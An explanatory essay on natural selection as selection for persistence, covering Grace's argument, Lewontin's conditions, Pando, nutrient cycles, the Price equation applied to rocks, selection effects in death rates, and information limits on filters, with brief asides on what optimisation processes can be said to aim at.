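# Natural selection as selection for what persists, and what it tells us about the goals of optimisation processes

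## What it means to say that natural selection favours whatever persists

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable varieties of organism become more common than others because they survive and reproduce better. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin explained it in detail the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. It explains how an organ as intricate as the eye could arise without a designer. Biologists say that selection "favours" a trait, meaning only that the trait spreads or lasts. But the word suggests purpose, so people who use it can easily start asking what selection was trying to achieve, such as whether it "wanted" human beings to have as many children as possible or to go on existing.

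Natural selection is usually said to favour having children, or more exactly inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. People descend from ancestors who did well on this measure, yet they use contraception and often stop at two children. Writers on artificial intelligence often tell this story as a warning that a process can select hard for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another. Katja Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, disputes the premise. She suggests that if selection can be said to have a goal for us, it is existence, and that humanity is doing rather well by that standard. Her disagreement with the usual story is largely about what "natural selection" means.

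### The standard account

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known version of the standard account in 1970. It has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces. The individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to future generations (heritability). In 1978 Lewontin restated the conditions more intuitively, requiring offspring to inherit traits from their parents, rather than fitness as such.

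In *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny illustrates the conditions with the taipan, a venomous Australian snake. If taipans differ in the strength of their venom, if the more venomous ones survive and breed better, and if their young resemble them, then taipans will evolve stronger venom. As an invented example that ignores the complications of mating, suppose that 50 snakes out of 100 have strong venom and leave three surviving young each, while the other 50 have weak venom and leave two. The next generation has 150 strong snakes and 100 weak ones, so the strong share rises from 50 per cent to 60, and a generation later it reaches 69. Now suppose instead that the strength of a snake's venom depends only on what it ate when young, not on inheritance. Strong snakes still leave more offspring, but half the offspring of both strong and weak snakes have strong venom, so the strong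 share stays at 50 per cent.

In living things, offspring resemble their parents mostly because of genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA, the long molecule that a cell copies before it divides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, genes make other genes and help to produce organisms and their traits. The biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a word that did not presuppose DNA, so he used "replicator" for anything that leaves copies of itself, where the copies inherit its features. Genes are the standard example, and Dawkins thought that pieces of culture might be another.

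In biology, fitness is a variant's expected contribution to later generations, which has little to do with health or strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that most philosophers of biology treat it as a disposition, like fragility. An animal can be very fit and still die in a landslide before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. Treating fitness this way is their answer to critics who have long complained that Darwin's theory amounts to no more than "the fittest leave the most offspring", which would be an empty statement if fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually had.

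An adaptation is a trait that became common because of what it did for the organisms that had it. The taipan's venom is an example, if Sterelny's account of it is right. Adaptations are the reason natural selection interests people outside biology, because they look as if someone designed them for a purpose.

Philosophers have described edge cases in which a population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions and does not evolve, or evolves without meeting all three. One case of the second kind bears directly on Grace's argument. The offspring inherit none of their parents' traits, but members of the population differ in how well they survive, and these differences alone change the population's make-up until it reaches a stable equilibrium.

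### The broad sense and where it came from

Grace starts from cases like that and drops reproduction as a requirement. On her definition, natural selection favours things that tend to exist. A thing can do well by arising easily, by lasting, or by causing copies of itself to appear, and doing all three is best. Genes qualify, as do ideas that come to mind and stay there, tools that people can think up and copy, shapes that many different physical situations produce, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Rocks have no offspring, so they have no differences in reproduction and no inheritance. Grace allows that this may not be the dictionary definition, but she thinks it describes the real force in the world and that the selection of genes is one facet of it.

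In 2017 the biologist W. Ford Doolittle called a process of this broad kind "persistence selection". The label is convenient because it leaves "natural selection" free for the standard sense.

The idea is much older than either of them. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, find similar remarks by the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka in 1922, the economist Herbert Simon in 1962 and the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen in 1989. They also list about a dozen names that authors have given it, including "survival in the existential game" and "ultrastability". They say it has so many names because few theorists, at least in evolutionary biology, have thought the phenomenon important enough to settle on one.

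The best-known version comes from *The replicators*, a chapter of Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins wrote that Darwin's survival of the fittest is a special case of a more general law, "survival of the stable". By a stable thing he meant any group of atoms worth naming, either because it lasts a long time or because there are many others like it. The Matterhorn qualifies because it lasts, while raindrops qualify because there are so many of them, even though each one is short-lived. He supposed that before life began, stable molecules on the early earth had already persisted in this way while others disappeared. Then a molecule formed that could copy itself, and natural selection in the ordinary sense began.

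Dawkins used persistence mainly as background. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard made it part of evolutionary theory itself, in a 2004 doctoral thesis at Duke University and in later papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because offspring can be hard to count in practice. Counting them requires knowing where one individual stops and the next begins, which is often unclear with clonal organisms, or with termites that live in partnership with a fungus. Some of these systems seem to adapt without reproducing at all. Van Valen had proposed measuring fitness by the control of energy, so that a fitter community controls more of it. Bouchard found that this measure accounted poorly for gains in efficiency, and he proposed persistence instead. On his account, one lineage, or line of descent, is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for some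 stated length of time. Having many offspring is then one powerful way to persist among several.

Bouchard's proposal is narrower than Grace's. It applies to lineages, which have ancestors and descendants, but not to rocks. It also requires a stated length of time, which Grace's definition does not.

Biologists still disagree about how the two kinds of selection fit together. Toman and Flegr treat natural selection as a special form of persistence selection that appears once things copy themselves. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, leave open whether natural selection is a special case of something broader. They recommend thinking in terms of persistence for tumours, microbial communities and prebiotic chemistry, where lines of descent are hard to trace, but they offer it as a way of describing such systems and deny that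 it adds a new evolutionary process.

### A truism and a stronger claim

Someone who says that selection favours whatever persists may have either of two claims in mind. One is very nearly a truism: lasting things accumulate. Toman and Flegr use the example of a snowstorm, and simple arithmetic is enough to show how it works. Suppose that two kinds of snowflake land on a patch of ground, a hundred of each every minute, and that flakes of one kind last ten minutes on average and flakes of the other kind last one. Once the numbers settle, the patch holds about a thousand of the durable flakes and a hundred of the fragile ones. In general

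number present = rate of arrival × average lifetime.

The Matterhorn lasts a very long time and raindrops arrive at a very high rate, so one formula covers both of Dawkins's examples. It does not require ancestors, inheritance or even competition. Toman and Flegr call the underlying principle an axiom, and Dawkins said that the earliest selection among molecules "had to happen by definition".

The other claim is substantive and has two parts, which people tend to treat as one. The first is that differences in persistence explain why some things in the world look designed. The second is that persistence is therefore the goal, either of the process or of the things it produced.

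Dawkins rejected the first part almost as soon as he had stated his law. He wrote that shaking atoms together until they fall into a stable pattern might produce a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but that the age of the universe would not be nearly long enough to make a man that way. Toman and Flegr, who think persistence has been badly neglected, concede that sorting by persistence alone works more slowly than natural selection and does not normally build complex adaptations. They think it explains long-run patterns, such as the prevalence of sexual reproduction. They report that the philosophers Samir Okasha and Peter Godfrey-Smith accept that the process occurs but consider it of little interest, Okasha because he thinks it cannot generate adaptations worth explaining.

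On the other side, Toman and Flegr point to numerical models that the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat published in 2014, in which things that at first differ only in how long they last gradually become true replicators. *How Information Evolves* (2026) goes further, claiming that selection needs no special starting conditions in any open chemical system with a steady supply of fresh material. Some molecular structures will outlast others and make up more of the mixture, so new structures will form out of them more often. That may well be right, but this process depends on more than survival, because the surviving structures also serve as building material for the next ones, unlike a rock at the foot of a mountain. The disagreement is therefore about whether a process without reproduction can be cumulative, with each step starting from what earlier steps kept. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by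 Cumulative Selection*, holds that it can, and that reproduction is only one way for selection to be cumulative.

The truism that lasting things accumulate does not support the second part, about goals. It is true of every history the world could have had, including histories without life, so it cannot show that selection was aiming at any particular one. The rock is at the foot of the mountain because gravity brought it down and nothing has since carried it off. It would be odd to add that the rock or the mountain was trying to bring this about. Saying more than this about human beings requires a further premise about what selection did to them that gravity did not do to the rock.

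### One history, two verdicts

The same behaviour and birth rates can count as failure or success, depending on how success is defined. If success means copies of one's genes, people in rich countries fall far short of what they could manage. Grace imagines that a population devoted to spreading its genes would respond to this much wealth with families of fifty. But the same people belong to a species that may last a very long time, which counts in their favour if success means continuing to exist.

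A reply beneath Grace's essay compares evolution to reinforcement learning, a method of training software by rewarding some of its behaviour, and asks what evolution's reward has been. It might have been copies of a gene in actual DNA molecules. It might also have included copies in an accurate computer simulation, or in any material that does the job of DNA, or it might have been the existence and spread of things in general. According to the reply, each of these rewards, and endlessly many others, would have produced the history of life so far. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other molecule, or uploaded themselves into simulations, that future would score highly on some of the rewards and zero on others. The history of life cannot show which reward is the right one, because the cases on which they disagree have not happened yet.

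This seems correct for rewards that are very similar, such as DNA and a chemical substitute for DNA. It is less convincing for the broadest item on the list, because gene-copying and long-run persistence have probably already conflicted. A variant might make its bearers breed faster but also make their species more likely to die out. Natural selection within the species would spread the variant, while persistence selection among species would remove the species that carry it over a longer period. Toman and Flegr base much of their argument on such conflicts. They describe natural selection as opportunistic, and argue that sorting by persistence can retain traits that disadvantage their bearers in the short run. So the historical record helps us choose between some of these definitions, though not all of them.

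The author of the reply sees no point in searching the list for the "truest" meaning of natural selection, and recommends asking which item best matches the situation one wants to draw a lesson about. That is sensible advice, provided that the choice comes before the verdict. A person who is free to pick the definition afterwards can convict humanity or acquit it at will. The same goes for any argument of the form "this process selects for X, so the process, or what it made, wants X", and these are the questions to put to one:

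- What lasts or recurs, over what period, and what counts as success?
- How much selection took place, and how much of the outcome was chance?
- Could the process build something complicated, or only filter what was already there?
- Does anything make copies, and what do the copies inherit?
- Which property caused the survivors to survive, and which ones merely came along with it?
- Is "wants" an apt word for what the process does?
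- What will the products of the process pursue when their circumstances change?

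## Stating what persists, for how long, and how success is counted

Anyone who claims that selection has favoured something because it persists needs to say what the thing is, what would count as the same thing later, how long it has to last, and how to measure its success. A reply to *Have we really forsaken natural selection* suggests that Grace may be confusing the survival of a group with the fitness of individuals. The two can differ, since a species may have excellent prospects while many of its members leave no descendants. But specifying the group is not enough, because it is surprisingly hard to say when a group, or anything else, is still the same thing.

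### What makes it the same thing later

Pando is a grove of quaking aspen in Utah that grew from a single seed. Its roots send up stems that look like separate trees. *Mule deer impede Pando's recovery*, by Rogers and McAvoy, gives its size as 43 hectares and about 47,000 stems. A stem lives for about 110 years on average. The mutations that have built up in Pando's tissues suggest that the grove is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old, a wide range because sequencing misses some mutations and reports others that are not there. On those figures, the stems have been replaced roughly 100 to 340 times. How remarkable it is that "aspens persist" therefore depends on whether the claim is about the stems or the grove.

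Pando remains the same grove because every stem came up from roots that lead back, through earlier roots, to one seed. By that criterion, it is the same grove even though its wood has all rotted and regrown, and its genes can change a good deal without making it a different one. Leaf samples from across the grove contain nearly 4,000 apparent mutations that arose after the seed formed, and any two samples share only about a quarter of theirs. The stems are therefore not quite genetically identical, though people often describe them that way.

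Pando illustrates the trouble with counting offspring that led Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, to turn to persistence. Pando has had an enormous number of offspring if new stems count as offspring, but perhaps very few if they count only as growth. A very old clone may also do very well at persisting but rather badly at reproducing. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, estimated the ages of aspen clones from their genes and found that male sexual fitness declines significantly as a clone gets older.

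The nitrogen cycle has even less to hold it together. Living things need nitrogen to make proteins and DNA, but most of them cannot use the gas in the air. Some microbes turn the gas into ammonium, others turn ammonium into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. Many unrelated species can carry out each step, and bacteria sometimes pass the genes for a step to other species. If one species dies out, another can take over its step and the cycle continues.

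Doolittle and his colleague Andrew Inkpen summed this up as "it's the song, not the singer", where the species are the singers and the song is the pattern of steps. Doolittle (2025) restates the idea in *Darwinizing Gaia* by saying that the pattern recruits its own performers. Ammonium that one microbe produces can support any other microbe able to use it, so while the cycle runs there is an opening for species that can perform its steps. Unlike Pando's present stems, which grew from its earlier ones, today's microbes in the nitrogen cycle need not descend from those that did the same work a million years ago. The cycle is the same only in that the same steps continue.

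Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents. For things that have no offspring, Doolittle proposes to replace inheritance with this kind of identity over time, meaning a thing's resemblance to its own earlier self. The proposal therefore depends on a criterion of sameness, because without one it has no substitute for heredity.

Descent is a very generous criterion for whether a lineage persists. Doolittle discusses LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, a cell from which all known life descends. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. LUCA's clade has lasted for billions of years and cannot end while any descendant of LUCA is alive, even if nothing alive resembles it. LUCA is therefore a great success if we count descent, even though cells resembling it died out long ago and other kinds took their place.

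The choice of what counts as persisting matters when people talk about the future of humanity. Grace hopes that humanity, or at least some important aspects of it, will exist for a very long time. A future in which our distant descendants are mindless parasites is a success if we count descent, but a failure if we count the survival of human thought and values.

### Telling one cycle from another

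The chemistry of the nitrogen cycle has changed too. When the oceans held little oxygen, much of their nitrogen was probably ammonium in deep water, whereas the modern ocean has a large store of nitrate. One could say that the cycle changed or that a new cycle displaced an old one. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, regard this ambiguity as a significant problem for the whole approach. It is hard to tell which cycles are variants of the same thing, and so possible competitors, and which are partners in a larger system.

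Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, try to solve it with a simple model. An essential element exists in three forms, and four species of microbe each carry out one reaction, A, B, C or D, that converts one form to another. There are two ways for the element to get back to where it started:

- short loop: form 1 → (A) → form 2 → (B) → form 1
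- long loop: form 1 → (C) → form 3 → (D) → form 2 → (B) → form 1

Both loops use reaction B. They could be two cycles that share a step or one cycle with a detour, and the chemistry gives no reason to prefer either description. The problem is worse in real nutrient cycles, which have many more branches and connections. Boyle and colleagues conclude that anyone who defines cycles only by their internal flows of material and energy cannot solve it.

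They resolve this by looking at how the loops affect the climate. In the model, reactions A and B together give off a by-product, which gradually reacts with a separate store of some substance. Once the whole store has reacted, it escapes all at once, much as warming might suddenly release greenhouse gas from frozen ground. The climate shifts, and past a certain threshold the shift stunts the species that carries out reaction C, which only the long loop needs. This is a good reason to count the loops as two cycles, because the short one changes the climate in a way that damages and, in the simulations, often eliminated the long one.

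The history of oxygen gives a real example, at least loosely. Some microbes developed a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and others came to breathe it. Much of the planet had been occupied by an older partnership, between microbes whose photosynthesis releases no oxygen and organisms that live without it. After oxygen built up in the air, roughly 2.3 billion years ago, the older partnership could no longer live on most of the earth's surface. It seems natural to call the two partnerships rivals.

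This answers Hermida and Okasha reasonably well for cases like oxygen, where the side effect is large and hard to reverse. It doesn't help with cycles that have no such effect on their surroundings, and Boyle and colleagues expect the process to matter mainly in rare, major upheavals. Their criterion also counts two cycles as distinct only when the side effects of one affect which of them lasts, so it is true by definition that distinct cycles affect each other's persistence. The more interesting question of which cycle will last is still open.

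### How long, and by what measure

Bouchard's definition of fitness doesn't specify a length of time, and choosing a different one can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one lizard species lives on a remote island with no predators, and a related species lives on the mainland. The island species has a 99 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, but it will die out within a million because its island will sink. The mainland species has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting a million. The island species is fitter over a thousand years and the mainland species is fitter over a million, so neither is better at persisting independently of the period chosen.

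The measure of success matters just as much as the thing and the period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an organism that is certain to leave one offspring with an organism that has an even chance of leaving none or two. If their descendants reproduce in the same way, each organism's expected number of descendants is one in every generation. But the first organism's line is certain to last, while the second's has a 50 per cent chance of surviving one generation, 37.5 per cent of surviving two, and only about 2 per cent of surviving a hundred. The second's average stays at one because the few lines that survive a hundred generations have about fifty members each. The two organisms are therefore equally successful by expected number of descendants, but the first is far more successful by the chance of having any descendants left. A definition of fitness that the philosophers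 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed in 2013 also ranks the first higher.

Comparisons across the whole of life are even more sensitive to the measure. If success means having the most individuals, the leading candidate is *Pelagibacter*, a tiny marine bacterium with very few genes. The usual estimate is around 10²⁸ cells, though that includes its close relatives. If success means having the most mass, plants are the most successful, especially trees. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants hold about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, while humans hold about 0.06 billion.

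If success is measured by energy flow, algae are among the strongest candidates, since about half of the world's photosynthesis takes place in the sea, nearly all of it in microscopic algae and bacteria. Grasses also capture a lot of energy, though grasslands probably capture less than forests do. Energy is hard to credit to a single organism, because the same energy passes from the grass to the cow and then to whatever eats the cow. Human beings do badly on all these measures, but they would rank near the top of single species by energy if the fuel they burn and the output of their power stations were included.

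Some of the measures depend on what counts as one individual. Pando can be counted as one individual or 47,000, but its weight is the same either way. Other measures favour organisms whose ancestors competed in a particular way. Trees are heavy largely because their ancestors competed for light by growing taller, which *Pelagibacter* never did. Fitness in the standard sense compares variants within a population and an environment, so it does not rank bacteria against trees. Anyone who wants such a ranking has to choose another measure, and that choice will probably determine which ranks higher.

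### Is it a tautology?

The old complaint that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase is even easier to make about persistence, because some people come close to saying that "what survives is what survives". Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) make this point in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, although they support the approach. Their subject is the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that life and its surroundings form a system that tends to keep the earth fit for life. They call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation" and think that, in its plainest form, it adds little to the remark that the earth must be habitable because otherwise nobody would be here to wonder about it. They do see a use for it as a null model, a baseline that more ambitious explanations have to beat.

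The usual defence of fitness, that it is a disposition like fragility, works for persistence too. A thing has a propensity to last before anyone knows whether it will, so one can estimate that propensity in advance and turn out to be wrong. Pando will survive only if young stems replace the ones that die, and Rogers and McAvoy warn that browsing animals, including mule deer, are hindering this. A biologist can estimate the grove's prospects now by counting the young stems that escape browsing.

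The same test separates good explanations of the past from empty ones. "Pando has lasted because it is persistent" only repeats the fact it is meant to explain. "Pando has lasted because its roots send up new stems after a fire" could have been false, and there are rival explanations, such as location. Pando stands at about 2,700 metres, and models suggest that the glaciers on its plateau stayed above 2,950 metres in the last ice age, so some of its long life may be due to where the seed fell.

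If fitness is a disposition, it is hard to say exactly what that disposition is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Organisms with more offspring on average are not always fitter, because year-to-year variation in offspring number usually hurts a lineage but sometimes helps it. The philosopher Robert Brandon's definition includes a term for this variation, but one has to study the particular case to know what form the term takes. Pence and Ramsey's formula is more general, but it covers an unlimited number of generations and requires assumptions about how populations behave.

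Persistence is simpler in this respect, because once the thing, the criterion of sameness and the period are fixed, the thing's fitness is one number, the probability that it will still be there at the end. But that number can be very hard to estimate when there is only one of the thing. Hermida and Okasha compare a single surviving lineage to one toss of a coin with a slight bias towards heads. If the coin lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias or luck was responsible.

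### The universe at heat death

A definition of success can avoid being a tautology and still be far too easy to satisfy. Heat death is a possible final state of the universe in which energy has spread out so evenly that nothing further can happen. It would last more or less for ever, since nothing would be left to disturb it. If success means only lasting, and anything at all is eligible, then heat death would be the most successful thing there will ever be, and forests and people would be much less successful because they last only briefly. I doubt that anyone who says selection favours existence means this, but the wording allows it.

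Setting a time limit does not help much. The universe will not reach heat death in the next million years, but a granite boulder will probably outlast an aspen grove over that period. Counting things instead of timing them does not help either, because hydrogen atoms vastly outnumber *Pelagibacter*. Hermida and Okasha insist that natural selection needs a population whose members differ, even when it works by persistence alone. That requirement rules out the universe, since there is only one to observe. But there are many planets, and lifeless ones may well stay that way for longer than life lasts on the others.

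The specifications that avoid counting a dead system as a success restrict the kind of thing that must persist and give it a criterion of sameness that a dead system fails. Bouchard's measure, for example, applies to lineages, and none exist at heat death, so that state scores zero. Specifying the nitrogen cycle also works, because the cycle consists of steps that something has to keep performing, and it ends when they stop. Arthur and Wilkinson add that selection by survival gains real explanatory power when the things that persist also change. A lineage, unlike a boulder, can acquire new ways of lasting.

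The person making the claim supplies these restrictions, since the truism about lasting things applies to boulders as well as lineages. Grace deliberately includes rocks, so her general definition can't answer the objection from heat death. Her claim about humanity is easier to defend, because it concerns a particular species and its chance of spreading to other stars, and events could prove it wrong. But the evidence for it has to come from what people can do and the dangers they face, and the general principle that selection favours existence adds very little.

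## Measuring how much selection has taken place

A boulder can last a very long time without reproducing, so a measure of selection that covers both boulders and aspens cannot depend on counting offspring. George Price, who wanted a mathematics of selection that went well beyond genes, published such a measure in 1970. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), published twenty years after his death, gives the example of fossils. Jaws survive burial better than most bones, so they are over-represented among the remains of early humans.

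Price noticed that scientists used "selection" in two senses. In one, a person picks the best apples from a box and ends up with a subset of the original apples. In the other, Darwin's, the later population consists of offspring, which are not a subset of their parents. Price covered both senses by pairing each original item with a "package" that holds whatever the item contributes to the later collection. The package may hold offspring, the item itself, or nothing, as with an apple left in the box. He defined selection in relation to a property as a non-random relationship between that property and the amounts in the packages, so a random draw does not count.

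### The Price equation applied to rocks

In an invented example, a hillside has 100 rocks, 50 hard and 50 soft. Each hard rock has a 0.9 chance of surviving a century, and each soft one has a 0.5 chance. On average, 45 hard rocks and 25 soft ones will be left, so the share of hard rocks rises from 0.50 to 45/70, or about 0.64.

Price's equation gives the same answer and works for any trait and any number of kinds. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines and points out that the later collection need not descend from the earlier one. Each kind of item has a starting share q of the collection, a fitness w and a trait value z. For rocks, fitness is the chance of surviving. This agrees with *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, which defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so a rock's fitness is one if it lasts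 and zero if it crumbles.

The average fitness of the whole collection, w̄, is the sum of q × w over all the kinds. A kind's share afterwards is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness:

new share = q × w / w̄.

If the items themselves do not change, the new average of the trait is the average of w × z divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives

change in average = (average of w × z − w̄ × z̄) / w̄.

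Statisticians call the expression in brackets the covariance of w and z. It is positive when items with more of the trait tend to be fitter, and negative when they tend to be less fit. So the equation becomes

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

*The Price equation program* (2018) scores the members of any two-type population as 1 or 0. If each hard rock has a score z of 1 and each soft rock a score of 0, the average score z̄ is the share of rocks that are hard. The average of w × z is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and w̄ × z̄ is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the covariance is 0.10. Dividing this by w̄, which is 0.7, gives a rise of 0.14 in the hard share, the same result as counting the rocks gives.

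The full equation has a second term, for changes in the items themselves:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (w × Δz) / w̄.

Here Δz is the difference between an item's trait and the trait of whatever it contributes later. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two terms selection and transmission. In living things, the transmission term covers any systematic difference between offspring and their parents, but it can matter for rocks too. Suppose hard rocks score 8 on a hardness scale and soft ones score 4, so that the average is 6. A century of selection raises the average to about 6.6. If weathering also takes one point off every rock that survives, the average ends up at about 5.6, so the rocks are softer than they were even though selection favoured hard ones throughout.

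Biologists also use the equation to study survival alone. *The 'algebra of evolution'* applies it to nestlings in a wild bird population, about 60 per cent of which survived from 13 to 41 days old. The trait is the genetic component of a nestling's earlier body mass. A bird's genes do not change in those four weeks, so the transmission term is zero by definition. The paper suggests that the equation may apply most realistically to wild populations in a single episode of survival like this.

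A trait can predict fitness perfectly and still be under almost no selection. If hard rocks had a 0.7001 chance of surviving a century and soft ones 0.6999, hardness would predict a rock's chances exactly, but the share of hard rocks would rise by less than one part in ten thousand over that time. The equation uses covariance, which, unlike correlation, depends on how large the differences are.

Chance can also produce a covariance. Suppose someone paints 50 of 100 identical rocks red, and 70 of the 100 survive. The red share of the survivors will typically differ from one half by about three percentage points through luck alone. A rise of 14 points would be very hard to attribute to luck. The rock example uses the number that actually survived, but Gardner uses expected fitness instead, to separate selection from chance.

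Researchers still have some discretion over what to include in expected fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two types of organism, one with six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, and the other with the reverse. Price's equation allows a researcher who can predict the weather to include it in expected fitness and call the resulting change selection, while one who cannot predict it may call the same change chance.

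### Why the process runs out

If the survival chances stay the same for five centuries, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Centuries | Hard rocks | Soft rocks | Hard share | Rise in the last century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 45 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 32.8 | 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

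The rises get smaller because there are fewer soft rocks left to lose. "How much selection" therefore has two answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a real conflict between two ways of modelling evolution. Some models measure selection by the fitnesses, which makes it as strong in the fifth century as in the first. Price's equation measures it by the covariance, which shrinks towards zero. A covariance near zero can mean either that hardness makes no difference to survival or that nearly all the soft rocks have already gone.

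The average chance of survival also has a limit. It starts at 0.70, reaches 0.76 after a century and approaches 0.90, but cannot go higher because no rock harder than the hardest original ever appears. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves more generally that, without mutation, a population's average fitness rises at each step in proportion to the variance in fitness, and stops rising when only the fittest of the original types are left. Rocks that crumble are also not replaced, so by the thirty-eighth century the expected number of hard rocks is below one.

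The table assumed that the survival chances stay the same, which does not follow from the equation. The current covariance is enough to find the next average but not the one after that. As *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains, finding the next covariance requires more detailed statistics about the population, and updating those requires still more detailed ones.

Some critics conclude that the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score one more goal than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly this. He sees the equation as a definition of selection and its parts, and leaves prediction to models with more assumptions. That seems a fair defence, but it also means that the equation cannot explain why hard rocks last longer.

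### Groups that grow tougher while their members stay the same

Rocks can crumble at any moment, so it is more natural to give each one a death rate, meaning its chance of being destroyed per year. Suppose that every rock's rate is fixed for good, and treat the rate itself as the trait in Price's equation. Over a short interval, a rock's chance of surviving is one minus its death rate times the length of the interval. Its fitness therefore falls exactly in step with its death rate, and the covariance of the two is minus the variance of the death rates, times the length of the interval. Average fitness over such a short time is almost exactly one, so dividing by it makes no difference. The result is

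speed at which the average death rate falls = variance of death rates among survivors.

Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, prove a more general version for populations whose members do change. The change in the average rate equals the average of the individual changes, minus the variance.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example with two groups. One, which makes up 80 per cent of the population at the start, has a constant rate of 0.06, and the other has a constant rate of 0.01. If these are yearly rates, the average begins at 0.05 and the variance is 0.0004, so the average at first falls by about 0.0004 a year. After 50 years, only about a quarter of the survivors belong to the high-risk group, and the average has fallen to 0.022. Anyone who saw only the average might think the members had grown tougher with age, although none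 of them had changed.

Vaupel and Yashin considered both people and machines. Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This may be because individuals reform, or because the people most likely to reoffend have already done so and left the group. Similarly, a batch of new devices may fail less often after the first few months only because the faulty ones have broken down.

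The average can fall while every member's rate is rising. Vaupel and Zhang imagine a group of childless women, half married and half not, and treat a first birth as leaving the group. The married women have first births at a rate of 0.5 a year and the unmarried women at 0.1, and both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance of the rates is 0.04, so the group's average rate falls by 0.02 a year.

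In human old age, the two effects may roughly cancel. Vaupel and Zhang report that the average death rate after the age of 110 seems to be roughly constant, at a level that gives about a 50 per cent chance of dying each year. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026) uses a model in which each person's death rate keeps climbing exponentially with age, even at 110, but the average among survivors levels off because frailer people die sooner.

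### How many bits a filter can supply

Another way to measure selection is to ask how much choosing it has done. Information theory measures choices in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. Picking one item out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. If a fraction f of a collection survives a filter, the filter can supply at most

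log₂(1/f) bits.

It can therefore supply up to one bit if half survive, and up to ten if one in 1,024 does.

The limit follows from a formula in *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay that compares selection among kinds to the way evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses. The information from one round of selection is

bits = average of log₂ w among survivors − log₂ w̄.

For a filter, w̄ is the surviving fraction f. No chance of survival exceeds 1, so the first term is at most zero and the total is at most −log₂ f, or log₂(1/f). A filter reaches this limit only if everything that survived was certain to survive.

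With 70 per cent of the rocks surviving, the limit for the first century is about 0.51 bits, but the filter supplies only about 0.06, because it spares half of the soft rocks and destroys some hard ones. Over five centuries it supplies about 0.71 bits. However long the process continues, it can never supply more than one bit about hardness, because the rocks were evenly divided between hard and soft at the start.

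A filter that supplies ten bits can set ten on-off switches, provided that the right setting was already in the collection, but ten bits are far too few to find the combination of a lock with a hundred dials.

Applying this limit to living populations has proved harder. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of two parents who have sixteen children, of whom two survive to breed. Because one in eight survives, selection can supply at most three bits, and probably supplies fewer because some of the deaths are bad luck. He estimated that mammals get roughly one bit per generation, and calculated that selection could preserve no more than about 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA against copying errors. His own computer simulation did not support this. In a later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution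 (post summary)*, he still thinks some limit is likely but concedes that this may not be the right argument for it.

Sexual reproduction is one complication, because it produces new combinations of genes for selection to act on. The physicist David MacKay argued that a sexual population can gain information much faster than one bit per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of about one bit with or without sex, and dismisses as absurdly unrealistic MacKay's assumption that the effects of genes on fitness simply add up. He accepts that his own proof is not rigorous. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general bound, but it depends on population size and how much members of the population vary in fitness. They also measure information differently, by comparing what evolves under selection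 with what would have evolved without it. The simple limit is safest to apply when a single filter acts on a fixed collection.

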